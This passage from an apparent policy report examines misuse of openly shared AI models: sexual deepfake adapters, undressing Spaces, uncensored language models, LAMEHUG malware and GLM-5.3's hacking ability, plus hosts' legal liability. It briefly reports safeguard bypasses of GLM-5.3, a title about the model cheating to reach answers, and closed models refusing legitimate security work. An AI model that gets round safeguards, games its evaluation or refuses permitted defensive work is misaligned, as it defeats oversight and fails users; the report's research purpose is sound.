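Because the count depends on uploaders' tags, it misses models without the tag and includes any tagged by mistake. Hawkins and colleagues also read the names and descriptions of 15,349 variants of two popular model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux. About 2,080 of these depicted an identifiable person, and 96% of those people were women. Only 197 of the 2,080 were on Hugging Face. But the researchers left out models with few downloads, so they would have missed an adapter that someone made of a colleague and shared with three friends.

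The tagged models averaged about 430 downloads each, but nobody can tell from a download whether the person ran the model or what they made with it. A fan may have made a harmless picture of a singer, and an archivist may have downloaded thousands of models without using any. Civitai also let people run some models on its own site without downloading them.

The evidence that people intended these models for sexual images is suggestive but incomplete. Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models "sexy" but only 0.2% "nude", though they had a reason to be discreet because Civitai banned sexual images of real people. In the sample the researchers read, about 12% of the models of real people also counted as sexual, usually because the person worked in pornography. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons, so they could not check what the models produced.

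### Sexual images from models not labelled sexual

For *Open-Source-AI-Generated Images*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2024) collected data on 87,042 models and 2.74 million images that Civitai's users had shared by 15 December 2023. Many images on the site list the models that made them, so the researchers could connect the two. They found that 37% of the sexual images were made by users asking for sexual content from models that were not labelled sexual.

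Hosts can therefore achieve only a limited amount by acting on labels. If Civitai had deleted every model labelled sexual, the models used to make more than a third of the sexual images would have stayed up, and users of the deleted models could have switched to them.

Users can also combine adapters. If one adapter adds B₁A₁ to a model's weights W and another adds B₂A₂, loading both gives W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂. Gorwa and Veale point out that Civitai hosted many models of real people alongside many pornographic ones, which made it easy to combine the two. A moderator who reviewed each adapter separately might find nothing that broke the site's rules.

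More recent tests suggest that general image models produce pictures almost as harmful as those from models specialised for harmful content. Wang and colleagues gave harmful requests to 170 of the specialised models in their survey and to 18 of the general models these were built on. An AI judge rated the pictures for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The general models averaged 3.07. The specialised models averaged 3.42 on the kind of harm they advertised, or 3.49 when the request included the trigger words their makers recommended. However, the score doesn't measure whether a picture resembles a particular woman, which is the main thing an adapter trained on her face adds.

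Wei and colleagues also have the best evidence on what people made with models of real people. About 10% of the posted images made with models of entertainers carried Civitai's sexual label, as did 14% of those made with models of influencers and streamers. These shares probably understate private use, because Civitai had tightened its ban on suggestive pictures of real people in mid-2023, and people who broke the rule had good reason not to post the results. Models of real people were downloaded 582 times on average, compared with 1,539 for other models.

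Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, extended the record to the end of 2024 with data on 40.6 million images and 231,252 models. The share of images that Civitai rated above its mildest level rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. The higher levels cover more than pornography, since the lowest of them includes revealing clothing and violence. Automatic classifiers also flag harmless pictures of women more often than harmless pictures of men.

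Civitai had marked 33,804 of the adapters in their data as depicting a real person. This is close to the 34,439 that Hawkins and colleagues found through a different label, which makes both counts more believable. But both cover the same site at about the same time, so adding them would count many models twice.

Some adapter files still contain the captions of their training pictures, which Wagner and Cetinic used as another clue to a model's purpose. Among the popular adapters whose captions they could read, about half had at least one sexual tag, and 5.6% had a term for sexualised drawings of children. Software writes most of these captions and can get them wrong, and an uploader can delete them. Even so, a host could use them to help identify the purpose of models with innocuous names without generating any pictures.

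They also tested Civitai's ten most popular full models with one-word requests for a woman and for a man. The women were mostly nude, while the men often wore professional clothes. This shows that someone who wants an ordinary picture of a woman may get a sexual one. But the test was small and some of the models specialised in sexual images, so it can't show how often this happens.

### Paying someone to make a model

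Civitai also ran a feature called Bounties, where users offered money for a model or picture they couldn't make themselves. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) covers 4,847 public requests from October 2023 to January 2025. The average payment was between $5 and $6, and 84% of the requests had ended in an award. About 62% were for an adapter, a tool that many people could reuse.

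The researchers identified 323 requests for pictures or models of real people, of whom 289 were women and 31 were men. They classed only 24 requests as sexual. That is probably too low, because the AI model that sorted the requests did not process explicit pictures. It sorted requests with such pictures by title and description alone, so it would have missed any in which only the pictures identified the person. A request with innocent examples could also be for an adapter that the buyer meant to use for pornography. But some of the other 299 requests were probably for harmless fan art.

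Civitai displayed a notice on some requests for real people, warning that it allowed only non-sexual images. The notice appeared on 86% of the non-sexual requests but on only 14 of the 24 sexual ones (58%). Civitai banned requests for real people in August 2024, but some were still on the site when Ghosh and colleagues wrote their paper.

In four cases, the requester claimed to be the person in the pictures or that person's spouse. One said so only after other users questioned the ethics of the request. The claims may be true, but the site had no procedure for asking the person in the pictures.

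Wang and colleagues traced 668 of the models in their survey to a single campaign that advertised custom models on three sites and reported 914 completed commissions. These figures cover all the campaign's models, so they don't show how many commissions involved a real person.

### What people asked Spaces to do

AI Forensics combined three tests in its July 2026 report on Hugging Face. The first, a code audit, found moderation in 3% of the audited Spaces. AI Forensics took up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces in each of 14 categories on 25 June and audited those that produced images or video. None of them checked the user's request or photograph. The 3% with moderation checked the finished result, usually with a filter supplied with Stable Diffusion, which blocks pictures that look sexually explicit. The audit gives no error rate, and the most-liked Spaces may differ from the rest.

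The second test addressed the objection that a missing filter does no harm if the model refuses the request. Seven of nine models undressed a person in an AI-generated photograph. The sample was small, but the researchers used a single, plainly worded request and did not try to bypass any safeguards. The models came from the top image-editing Spaces, which visitors were likely to come across.

For the third test, AI Forensics built its own image-editing Spaces and ran them for a week. Visitors could upload a picture and type a request, but always got an error message. After the researchers removed duplicates, they had 1,081 requests in 33 languages, and an AI model sorted them. The numbers in the last column below are calculated from the published percentages and may be off by a few.

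| Type of request | Share | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 73% of all requests | 789 |
| Undressing or sexualising the person in the picture | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| Targeting a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |
| Involving a recognisable person | 3.6% of all requests | 39 |

Women made up 95% of the people whom users wanted to undress or sexualise. The rest of the 1,081 requests were for everyday edits, such as removing a background or restoring an old photograph.

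AI Forensics calls the 73% a lower bound because it hadn't advertised the Spaces as sexual. That is reasonable for comparison with Spaces that do, but it may not hold for image editing in general. Someone restoring a family photograph can use a well-known app, while people those apps have refused may try one unfamiliar Space after another. People who got the error message may also have reworded their request and tried again, and removing exact duplicates wouldn't catch those repeats. AI Forensics recorded no accounts or internet addresses, so it can't say how many people sent the 1,081 requests.

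The sorting is also uncertain, because the researchers checked some of the AI model's decisions by hand but published no error rate. This matters most for the 53 requests about minors, since a person's age is often hard to judge from a picture and a dozen mistakes would change the figure considerably. But even half that number would be disturbing for a few obscure Spaces in one week.

It is also unclear how many of the people were real. AI Forensics says most requests concerned ordinary people, not celebrities, but that it couldn't tell how many of the pictures were AI-generated. Some users may have uploaded pictures of themselves or a partner who had agreed. The number of victims therefore can't be inferred from the 655 requests, though they are good evidence of what people want these Spaces to do.

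### The ethics of the decoys

Like Kilcher's bots, the decoys deceived strangers for research, but AI Forensics limited the risks much more carefully. It generated no pictures, collected no identifying information about users, and put a notice on the Spaces asking people not to submit personal information or material they had no right to use. It also avoided wording that might encourage sexual requests.

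These measures mainly protected the users, though the error message also kept the Spaces from producing new abuse. But AI Forensics still received pictures of people who hadn't agreed to take part. It argues that the public interest outweighed the risks, including the risk that publicity would lead more people to such tools. That seems right for a one-week test, but the argument would be weaker for a long-running one.

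AI Forensics sent its findings to Hugging Face before publication and used some of the company's feedback. It also found that Hugging Face users had posted articles comparing undressing services on price and how well they preserved the person's face. A moderator could judge those articles without testing a model.

### Running a model and storing one

Hugging Face only supplies a file when it stores a model, but when a Space runs on its computers, the company takes part in making each picture and has a chance to stop it.

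Hugging Face could check photographs, requests and results for every Space that runs on its machines, even if the Space's maker added no filter. This would deal with the problem Wei and colleagues found with labels, because a filter on results works regardless of what the model is called. But Hugging Face would have to process users' private pictures more closely, and the filter would sometimes block lawful nudity or medical images.

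Other companies also run models for their customers. Wang and colleagues found two that offered 3,930 of the surveyed image models through an API, which lets other programs request pictures. Those companies could apply similar checks.

But a company's control over the computers that run its model helps only if the company uses that control. Elon Musk's company xAI runs its chatbot Grok on its own servers, and users can't download the image model Grok uses. *Video Deepfake Abuse* cites a count of 7,751 sexualised images that Grok produced in one hour in January 2026, after people began using its editing feature to undress others.

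### How developers' choices shape video deepfakes

*Video Deepfake Abuse*, which first appeared in December 2025, examines the companies that train the models. The researchers searched Reddit, Civitai and an archive of Civitai's models for the names of ten popular families of video models with downloadable weights. Alibaba's Wan family accounted for 40% of the search hits in three sexual forums on Reddit but only 16% in three ordinary ones. Search hits are a crude measure, since a post may mention a model that its author never used, and "Wan" is also a surname.

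The strongest evidence that training choices matter comes from images. Stability AI trained the first versions of Stable Diffusion on pictures from the web with little filtering, and then removed adult material before training version 2. It didn't report what it had done for the next major version, SDXL. The researchers counted the variants of each on Civitai:

| Version | Variants tagged sexual | Sexual variants per 100 others |
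|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | 37,075 | 49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 186 | 20 |
| SDXL | 19,015 | 69 |

The fall in sexual variants from 37,075 to 186 exaggerates the effect of filtering, because people made few variants of version 2 for any purpose. The ratios imply that non-sexual variants also fell, from about 76,000 to about 930. The share of variants that were sexual fell much less, but still substantially. Some forum users said that people had abandoned version 2 because it couldn't produce nudity, so the filter may also partly explain why the version was generally unpopular. Filtering probably made a difference, but these counts can't establish how large.

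Developers rarely publish enough information for anyone to check their safeguards. None of the ten developers reported further training after the main run to suppress sexual content, or releasing the model in stages. Alibaba's technical report has one sentence about filtering. The researchers wrote to all ten and received one brief reply, from the makers of CogVideoX, who said they had filtered the data and tested the model but gave no details.

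The analysis concludes that developers who release capable video models without such safeguards foreseeably contribute to abuse, and that platforms make the abuse worse if they don't look for models designed for it. Both conclusions are plausible, but the researchers measured sexual content in general and assumed that non-consensual content follows the same pattern, because searching for non-consensual content would have raised legal and ethical problems. They later searched Civitai and Hugging Face for suggestive words and found over 29,000 models, but this count adds little evidence because the words included "realistic" and "girl".

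### From a model to a victim

The name on a model is the clearest link between it and an identified person. Wagner and Cetinic found 16,078 different names among the adapters of real people, though they relied on software to extract them. Wang and colleagues found 16 models of particular social media creators that, according to the models' makers, were trained on the creators' own posts. One was trained on pictures from the creator's OnlyFans, X, Instagram and Reddit accounts. Hawkins and colleagues found no mention of the depicted person's consent in any model card they examined. Making such a model can wrong the person even if nobody uses it to make a sexual picture.

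None of these studies follows a model from a hub to a sexual image of a named person and then to what happened to that person. Hawkins and colleagues have names and downloads but no pictures. Wei and colleagues have only the pictures that people chose to post on Civitai. AI Forensics has requests, but it produced no pictures and doesn't know who most of the people in them were.

Two sources report harm to victims, but neither identifies the models that produced the images or where people got those models. Hawkins and colleagues cite a survey in which 15% of US high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school. *Video Deepfake Abuse* cites the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse imagery, which discovered 26,362% more lifelike AI videos of child sexual abuse in 2025 than in 2024. The videos often showed recognisable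 real children. An increase that large means the 2024 number was small, but the harm to those children is plain.

The connection should be easier to study on X, where people could ask Grok for pictures in public posts. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) analyses sexual images made there without consent. It also cites research in which people who reported intimate images found platforms' procedures opaque and often hostile, so counts of official complaints are likely to leave out many victims.

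Police and victims' helplines could supply some of the missing information about model hubs. Police can record which adapters are on the computers they seize, and helplines can ask whether anyone knows which app or model produced the pictures. If most pictures came from apps that run a model for the user, filters on those apps would deserve priority. If most came from downloaded adapters, hosts would have a stronger reason to remove adapters made to depict private individuals before others can copy them.

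## Evidence of misuse of language models

Misuse of a language model is harder to recognise than a fake nude, because a scam email written by a chat model looks much like one written by a person. Researchers have therefore counted uncensored models, the applications that run on them and the offers criminals post on forums. They have found many people offering harmful uses, but few crimes traceable to a model from a hub.

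### Ten models with almost half the downloads

Lin and colleagues report that the 11,598 uncensored models UFinder flagged on Hugging Face had about 179 million downloads in total, an average of 15,461 each. Twenty-five of them had over a million downloads each. Uploaders added 42 such models in April 2023 and 872 in March 2025.

The download total greatly overstates the demand for models with their safeguards removed, because Lin and colleagues' definition also includes base models, which are trained to continue text but not to refuse requests. The most downloaded model on the list, at over 19 million, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, a general-purpose base model from the French company Mistral AI. Programmers build many kinds of ordinary products on it.

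| Models on the list | Downloads | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Five base models from Mistral AI and EleutherAI | 50 million | 28% |
| The other five of the ten most downloaded | 35 million | 20% |
| The remaining 11,588 | 94 million | 53% |

None of the ten has "uncensored" in its name, and most of the second five are general chat models. Without the ten, the average falls to about 8,100 downloads, which still includes less popular base models. Lin and colleagues don't count base models separately, so nobody can correct the figure of 11,598 in the same way.

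Their definition is suited to counting the models a criminal could use, including base models, which take more skill to use than chat models but won't refuse. It is misleading only when people take the total as a measure of how many uploaders set out to remove safeguards, or how many users wanted them removed.

The researchers also searched the models' tags and descriptions for advertised uses. The most common was general uncensored content (5,056 models), followed by sexual role play (3,446). Far fewer advertised hacking (413) or hateful and insulting speech (238). These figures are a better measure of how uploaders promote their models than of how people use them, because a model not advertised for any particular use can still write malware.

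About 17% of the models carried Hugging Face's adult-content tag. Uploaders can add the tag themselves, so it doesn't measure enforcement, although Lin and colleagues treat it as a sign that the company had found a breach of its policy.

### Why 10a Labs counted 3,471 models

10a Labs found 3,471 original uncensored models, less than a third of Lin and colleagues' figure. Most of the difference comes from compressed copies, which Lin and colleagues include in their total and 10a Labs counts separately.

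| | Lin and colleagues | 10a Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Upload dates | March 2022 to mid-2025 | January 2024 to early March 2026 |
| Base models that nobody altered | Included | Excluded |
| Compressed copies | 8,647 | 8,164 |
| All other models, including merges | 2,951 | 4,018 |
| Total | 11,598 | 12,182 |

When counted the same way, the totals differ by only 5%. This is partly a coincidence, because 10a Labs covered the surge in uploads after November 2025 but left out the earlier models and the unaltered base models. The 3,471 figure is the better measure of how many models people deliberately stripped of safeguards, while the larger totals are more useful for estimating how many files a host would have to deal with.

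### What people build with uncensored models

Lin and colleagues began their search for web applications with 853 sites that advertised uncensored services. They narrowed these to 188 that appeared to generate text, then tried to identify the models these sites used from settings pages, users' discussions and network traffic. They succeeded for 65 sites, of which 52 used at least one uncensored model available on Hugging Face.

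Of those 52 applications, 37 offered sexual role play, 15 offered uncensored chat, 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code, and 8 offered sexual stories. Some offered more than one of these. The sample can't show how common such services are among AI applications in general, because the researchers started from sites that advertised them.

Researchers found 229 applications on GitHub that used uncensored models. Two security professionals read the code and documentation and judged most of the applications benign, including document tools and voice assistants. They classed 14 as malicious, of which 11 were for sexual role play and three for sexual stories. The role-play group includes a chatbot that imitates Hitler.

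The paper's abstract refers to "hundreds of malicious applications", but the researchers' labels support only 57 (43 websites and the 14 GitHub projects). Most of the 57 offer sexual fiction, which is lawful for adults in many countries. Counting it as cybercrime alongside malware makes the problem look larger and more uniform than it is.

Journalists reported that data stolen from Muah.AI, a website used for sexual role play, included prompts describing child sexual abuse. Muah.AI forbids such prompts and has begun removing them, but some users have looked for ways around the rule. The site had over 14,000 active users on the chat service Discord and charges $19.99 a month or more for extra features. Lin and colleagues found that it ran quantised copies of two uncensored models from Hugging Face under new names.

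10a Labs examined a larger set of GitHub projects and classed 411 of 1,643 applications (25%) as explicitly malicious, compared with 6% in the earlier study. An application counted as malicious if it was for hacking, fraud or making malware, or for content "that specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails". The last criterion is broad enough that it could cover a pornographic chatbot.

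It classed the other 1,232 as ambiguous, meaning people could use them for good or ill. It classed none as harmless, although 16% of all the applications were tools for processing documents. As with the model counts, an AI model did the sorting and no person checked it. The 25% is therefore a rough estimate of how many developers advertise a harmful purpose, and a human reviewer might have arrived at a figure such as 15% or 35%.

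Lin and colleagues searched for the names of particular models, while 10a Labs also searched for terms describing applications. 10a Labs found 257 cybersecurity tools and nine dedicated malware generators. The cybersecurity tools would be especially hard to sort into malicious and legitimate ones, because a program that attacks a network may belong to a criminal or to a company testing its own defences.

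Most of these projects seem to have a small following. GitHub users can star projects they like, and the 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars in total, an average of about seven each. One developer's hacking chatbot had 201 stars, and the same developer's malware generator had 25. However, stars don't measure use, and criminals might well avoid starring the projects they use.

### Malware that called a model through Hugging Face

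In July 2025 Ukraine's Computer Emergency Response Team, CERT-UA, discovered malware that relied on a language model while running. Attackers had emailed government bodies a file that appeared to come from a ministry, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “LameHug” Malware Deploys AI-Generated Commands*. The file contained LAMEHUG, which steals information. Security Affairs' *LameHug* explains that LAMEHUG sent task descriptions to Qwen2.5-Coder, a coding model from Alibaba, through Hugging Face's API. The model returned commands for the infected computer to run.

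MITRE's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack methods, describes LAMEHUG as the first known malware to build AI into an attack in this way. MITRE attributes it to APT28, a hacking group controlled by Russian special services, but CERT-UA had only moderate confidence in that link. The malware's use of Hugging Face is much better established, because investigators found it in the program's code.

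The model probably contributed little to the attack. Splunk's *Analytics Story*, a guide to detecting the malware, shows that the generated commands listed the computer's settings and running programs and copied files into a folder. A competent programmer could have written these commands into the malware beforehand. Newly generated commands might help the malware evade software that looks for known ones, but Splunk points out that traffic to Hugging Face is unusual on most company networks, so defenders could look for that traffic. OffSeq's *Analyzing LAMEHUG* describes the attack as a proof of concept, which seems right.

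A ban on uncensored models wouldn't have stopped LAMEHUG, because it used Qwen2.5-Coder, an ordinary release. But the attackers relied on Hugging Face's service, so Hugging Face could have cut off their access once it knew about the misuse, as it can with a Space.

### What criminals advertise, and how good the evidence is

Lin and colleagues also examined 16,106 listings from three underground forums. They found 32 that involved uncensored models, which together named 61 different such models. Twenty of the 32 promoted applications. In the other 12, experienced users explained how to build a private substitute for the malicious chatbots that criminals sell, such as WormGPT.

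The search relied on models' names, so it would have missed any seller who kept the model secret. It also depended on sellers telling the truth. WormGPT's sellers said it ran on GPT-J, but they wanted to impress customers and had no reason to welcome checks. The instructions are more informative in one respect, because the people who posted them were recommending models to other criminals rather than selling a product.

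| Case | Evidence that someone used a model from a hub | Evidence of harm |
|---|---|---|
| LAMEHUG | Strong: investigators found the calls in its code | Attackers targeted real officials, but the model probably added little |
| Muah.AI | Fairly strong: users discussed the models on the site's own Discord server | Reports of prompts describing child sexual abuse |
| WormGPT and similar products | Weak: sellers' claims | Advertised for crime, with no victim traced to the model |
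| Instructions on forums | Strong that criminals recommended such models, weak that readers used them | None |

Both of the better-supported cases involved services that left traces outside a criminal's own computer. Someone who privately runs a downloaded model to write scam emails leaves far fewer traces. The small number of documented cases is therefore poor evidence of how common misuse is.

### GLM-5.3 and the rising stakes

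The harm that a misused model can do depends on its abilities. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit software flaws with little human help. Anthropic gave it only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), reported that the open model GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind. GLM-5.3, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, is the base model for the variant that Hugging Face removed in October.

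Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, gives the scores from two of Anthropic's tests:

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Complete attacks on known flaws in a browser component | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 attempts |
| Taking control of open-source programs, 100 tasks | 4% | 6% |

The first result is roughly a tie. On the second test, GLM-5.3 succeeded four times and Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, never did. Anthropic regards this as a sign that GLM-5.3 has crossed a threshold, but the difference is weak evidence on its own. In a less formal trial with a more striking result, a researcher set GLM-5.3 to work on a popular browser for a day, spent less than an hour attending to it, and got a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

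Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers conclude that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious hackers can do, but acknowledge that it can also help defenders.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it competes with Z.ai and keeps its own weights private. Others have confirmed the part about hacking ability. Fasano and colleagues cite an assessment by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which ranked GLM-5.3 first among open models for hacking. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular also saw the model succeed at multi-stage attacks. An outside check is more important for the comparison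 of safeguards, because Anthropic chose the techniques and already knew its own defences.

In August Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai was delaying the release of the weights by about two weeks to assess the model and strengthen its safeguards, and that it planned to reserve the most sensitive functions for verified users. Judging by Anthropic's results, these measures did not achieve much.

Open models have been quickly catching up with closed models in hacking ability. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, estimated in July 2026 that the best open models were 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for those released in the first nine months of 2025. However, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes a joint US and UK test in July in which the open model Kimi K3 never reached the most severe outcome on 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so on about 20.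 CAISI still found that Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2, which had led the open models only a month earlier.

By 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai released the weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. According to Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert takes this as a reason not to ban open models. The absence of attributed attacks counts against the most alarming predictions, but a month is a short time to carry out an attack, discover it and identify the model used, and investigators may never identify the model.

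### The marginal-risk argument

Kilcher and Young both defended releasing their models by pointing to what people could already get. Many defenders of open models turn this into a general rule, and argue that critics should have to show what a model adds to the means people already have. The extra harm, or marginal risk, is a subtraction:

marginal risk = harm if the model is shared − harm if it isn't

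The second term is the difficult one because it depends on what else people could get. In a made-up example, 1,000 people download an uncensored model to write scam messages. Each can send 10,000 messages a month with a model, or 1,000 by hand.

| Without this model, they would | People | Messages with it | Messages without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use another model | 900 | 9,000,000 | 9,000,000 |
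| Write by hand | 60 | 600,000 | 60,000 |
| Give up | 40 | 400,000 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 10,000,000 | 9,060,000 |

This model adds 940,000 messages a month, about 9% of the total its users send. If hosts removed every comparable model, the 900 scammers who would have switched to another one would also have to write by hand or give up. If they did so in the same proportions as the others, the scammers would send only 600,000 messages a month, so the models together add 9.4 million, or 94% of the total. Both calculations are correct. An uploader deciding about one model will naturally cite the first, but a host writing a rule for all of them should use the second, adjusted down for models that would remain available elsewhere.

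The burden of proof also matters, because hardly anyone can observe what people do with downloaded models, so whichever side has to prove its case will usually fail. Researchers could get some evidence from experiments in which volunteers attempt a harmless imitation of a criminal task, some with an uncensored model and others with an ordinary model or a search engine. Comparing how well and how fast they work would show how much a model adds to one person's ability, but not how many people would use it for crime.

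People can already write slurs and insults without help, so a model mainly adds volume and variety, as GPT-4chan's bots did. This ability is also very hard to keep out of open models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that removing harmful material from training data may work better against complex abilities, such as helping to make weapons, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. The Hitler chatbot was built on a research model with only 410 million weights, and it answered nearly all of 192 hateful or Hitler-related requests.

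One more general-purpose insult generator therefore adds little risk. A model tuned to harass a particular person, or to write abuse in a language that filters handle badly, could add more. People who train filters do benefit from models that generate abuse, but they can usually get the same benefit from a shared set of examples.

**Fraud.** Lin and colleagues found that the uncensored models in their test answered 79% of requests about fraud and deception, compared with 25% for ordinary models. This gap may overstate how much uncensored models help criminals, because a scam email often contains nothing that a model would recognise as criminal. For example, someone can ask an ordinary chat model for a polite reminder about an unpaid invoice and send it to people who owe nothing.

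A downloaded model adds privacy and scale, since no company can see the requests or close the account. Paid services already offer some of this. 10a Labs found that the company Venice.ai had commissioned an uncensored model and sold access to it alongside mainstream ones. So a ready-made download probably helps fraudsters somewhat, mostly by saving them money and trouble, but no one has measured how much.

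How much a language model helps with a cyberattack depends heavily on the model. The one used by the LAMEHUG malware added next to nothing, while GLM-5.3 may let people attempt attacks that would otherwise need a skilled team. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that criminal groups don't lack any single skill, and that private AI agents could change their work by helping with many tasks at once. Saxe notes that criminals have also used closed models for hacking, but the companies that run those models can detect this.

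In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) thinks that restricting closed models no longer keeps attackers from getting similar abilities. If so, the next open model of similar strength will give attackers less new ability than GLM-5.3 did, and delaying a release would help most when the model is the first one without safeguards to reach a new level of ability.

An uncensored variant of GLM-5.3 is a different case, because the original was already easy to misuse. Vonk estimates that removing its safeguards costs about $1,200. People who download a finished variant need neither that money nor the skill to remove the safeguards themselves, which could matter to an amateur but hardly to a state. Most of the added risk came from Z.ai's decision to publish the weights.

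A fair assessment must also count the benefits to defenders. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* describes how two leading closed models refused a software team's requests for security work, much as closed models had refused Hugging Face after it was attacked. Such teams need a model that will examine their code for flaws so they can fix them. Attackers can use the same model to search for flaws in programs whose owners haven't yet looked for them or installed the fix.

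## Liability: disclaimers and the law

When someone uses a downloaded model to hurt another person, that user is usually the most to blame and the hardest to find. The injured person may turn instead to the uploader, or to the host, which is easy to find and has money to pay damages. Hugging Face wrote its terms of service to shield itself from such claims, but they bind only people who agreed to them. Everyone else's position depends on the law, which changed when the EU began applying a ban on 2 December 2026.

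### What users agree to

Hugging Face's 2022 terms, including the cap on damages, still apply, as shown by a May 2026 copy in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Terms of Service*. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) lists an edit that month, which only renamed a support product.

Under Hugging Face's terms, uploaders are "solely responsible" for what they post, and they promise that it is lawful and infringes nobody's rights. This clause assigns responsibility between the company and the uploader, but it doesn't prevent a court from holding both liable to a third party.

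Under Hugging Face's terms, anyone who downloads a model does so at their own risk. If a program hidden in a model file steals a user's passwords, Hugging Face can cite this clause against the user.

Hugging Face also provides everything "as is", which means it doesn't promise that a model is accurate, secure or free of viruses. An employer who downloads a biased tool for sorting job applications can't claim that the company guaranteed it would be fair.

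Under the damages cap, neither Hugging Face nor the user has to pay for indirect losses such as lost profits, and neither side's total liability can exceed what the user paid Hugging Face in the 12 months before the claim, or $50 for a free service. A customer who pays $20 a month could recover at most $240. These limits don't apply to fraud, gross negligence, recklessness, or wilful or criminal misconduct.

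Under the indemnity, users agree to pay Hugging Face's legal costs and any damages if someone sues over what they uploaded. This includes anything a stranger does with a user's login details, so it could cover a stolen token. The indemnity may be worth little in practice, because Hugging Face has to let the uploader control the defence and would probably not want to do that with an anonymous hobbyist. The exceptions to the liability cap also don't mention the indemnity, so someone who carelessly published a biased model on a free account could argue that they owe no more than $50. Someone who deliberately made a sexual adapter of a colleague would have a much weaker argument, because the cap has an exception for wilful misconduct.

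### A victim who signed nothing

Suppose a man with a free account uploads an adapter he trained on a colleague's Instagram pictures. A second user, also on a free account, downloads it and makes fake nudes of her, which spread around her workplace.

| Claim | Effect of the terms |
|---|---|
| The uploader sues Hugging Face for deleting the adapter | Any damages stop at $50 |
| The second user sues Hugging Face because the file damaged a computer | The user accepted the risk, and the $50 cap applies |
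| Hugging Face asks the uploader to cover its legal costs | He owes them under the indemnity, if the company can find him |
| The woman sues any of the three | None, because she agreed to nothing |

The cap's wording also covers liability to "any third party", but an agreement between Hugging Face and its users can't waive the rights of someone outside it.

Hugging Face, however, treats everyone who accesses its site as having accepted the terms. If the woman opened the adapter's page to see what it was, the company could argue that she had accepted the cap, the jurisdiction of the New York courts and a one-year deadline for claims. That argument looks weak, because she had no clear reason to notice any terms and her complaint concerns what other people did with her face. It would be somewhat stronger if she had created an account to report the adapter. She could avoid the problem by complaining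 by email or through a lawyer.

### What a host knows about a model

In the EU, Article 6 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) protects hosts from liability for content their users store, as long as the host doesn't know the content is illegal or, once it knows, quickly removes or blocks it. When someone claims damages, a host can also lose this protection if it knew facts that made the illegality obvious. Article 8 forbids authorities to make hosts monitor everything they store. A host that loses its protection is liable only if a national law makes it responsible.

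A user's notice counts as knowledge if a careful host could tell from it, without a detailed legal study, that the content is illegal. This works reasonably well for a picture, because the woman shown in it can send a link and explain that she didn't consent, and a moderator can look at the image.

A moderator reviewing an adapter has a file of numbers, a name and perhaps an empty model card. The host may not know what the file produces, and even if it does, it may not know whether offering the file is illegal. If the uploader has posted sexual sample pictures, the host can judge those like any others. If the filename combines a woman's name with "nude", the purpose is plain enough. But if the name doesn't indicate the adapter's purpose, the woman may have only a fake picture that someone sent her, which doesn't reveal which model made it.

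Transformer sent Hugging Face a list of links to deepfake models, and the company removed only some of them in July 2025. Once it had the list, Hugging Face knew where the files were and, from their names, what they were supposed to do. It had good grounds to remove them under its own rules. It is less certain that the company knew of anything *illegal*, because the EU did not yet ban such tools and a breach of a company's policy isn't necessarily a breach of the law.

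Knowledge is even harder to establish for biased or hateful models. A tool that marks down women leads to unlawful discrimination when an employer relies on it, but the model file also has lawful uses, including research on bias. Hate speech laws deal mainly with what people say in public, so a notice that a model can write slurs would not normally prove that storing it is illegal.

Judges disagree about whether a model contains its training material. In November 2025 the High Court in London held that the weights of Stable Diffusion were not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs, because the weights did not store them. A week later a Munich court held that OpenAI's models did contain song lyrics they had memorised. Both were first-instance rulings in copyright cases, and neither concerned a hub. But a lawyer could use the Munich court's reasoning to argue that a model's weights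 contain illegal images.

A host that knows about one harmful adapter must also decide how to handle copies. In a 2019 case against Facebook, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that national courts may order a host to remove identical posts, as well as equivalent posts that it can find without making a new assessment of each one. Hash matching could find identical adapters. A quantised or disguised copy might count as equivalent, but no court appears to have decided this.

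The same court limited hosts' protection in December 2025. Someone had placed an advertisement on a Romanian website that used a woman's photographs and falsely offered sexual services in her name. The court held that the site's operator shared responsibility for her personal data and that the hosting rules didn't exempt it from its data protection duties, which included checking such advertisements before publishing them. The case concerned classified advertisements and the rules that preceded Article 6. If courts extended the ruling to hubs, a host might have to ask for proof of consent before publishing an adapter of a named person, rather than only responding to complaints.

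### When the host runs the model

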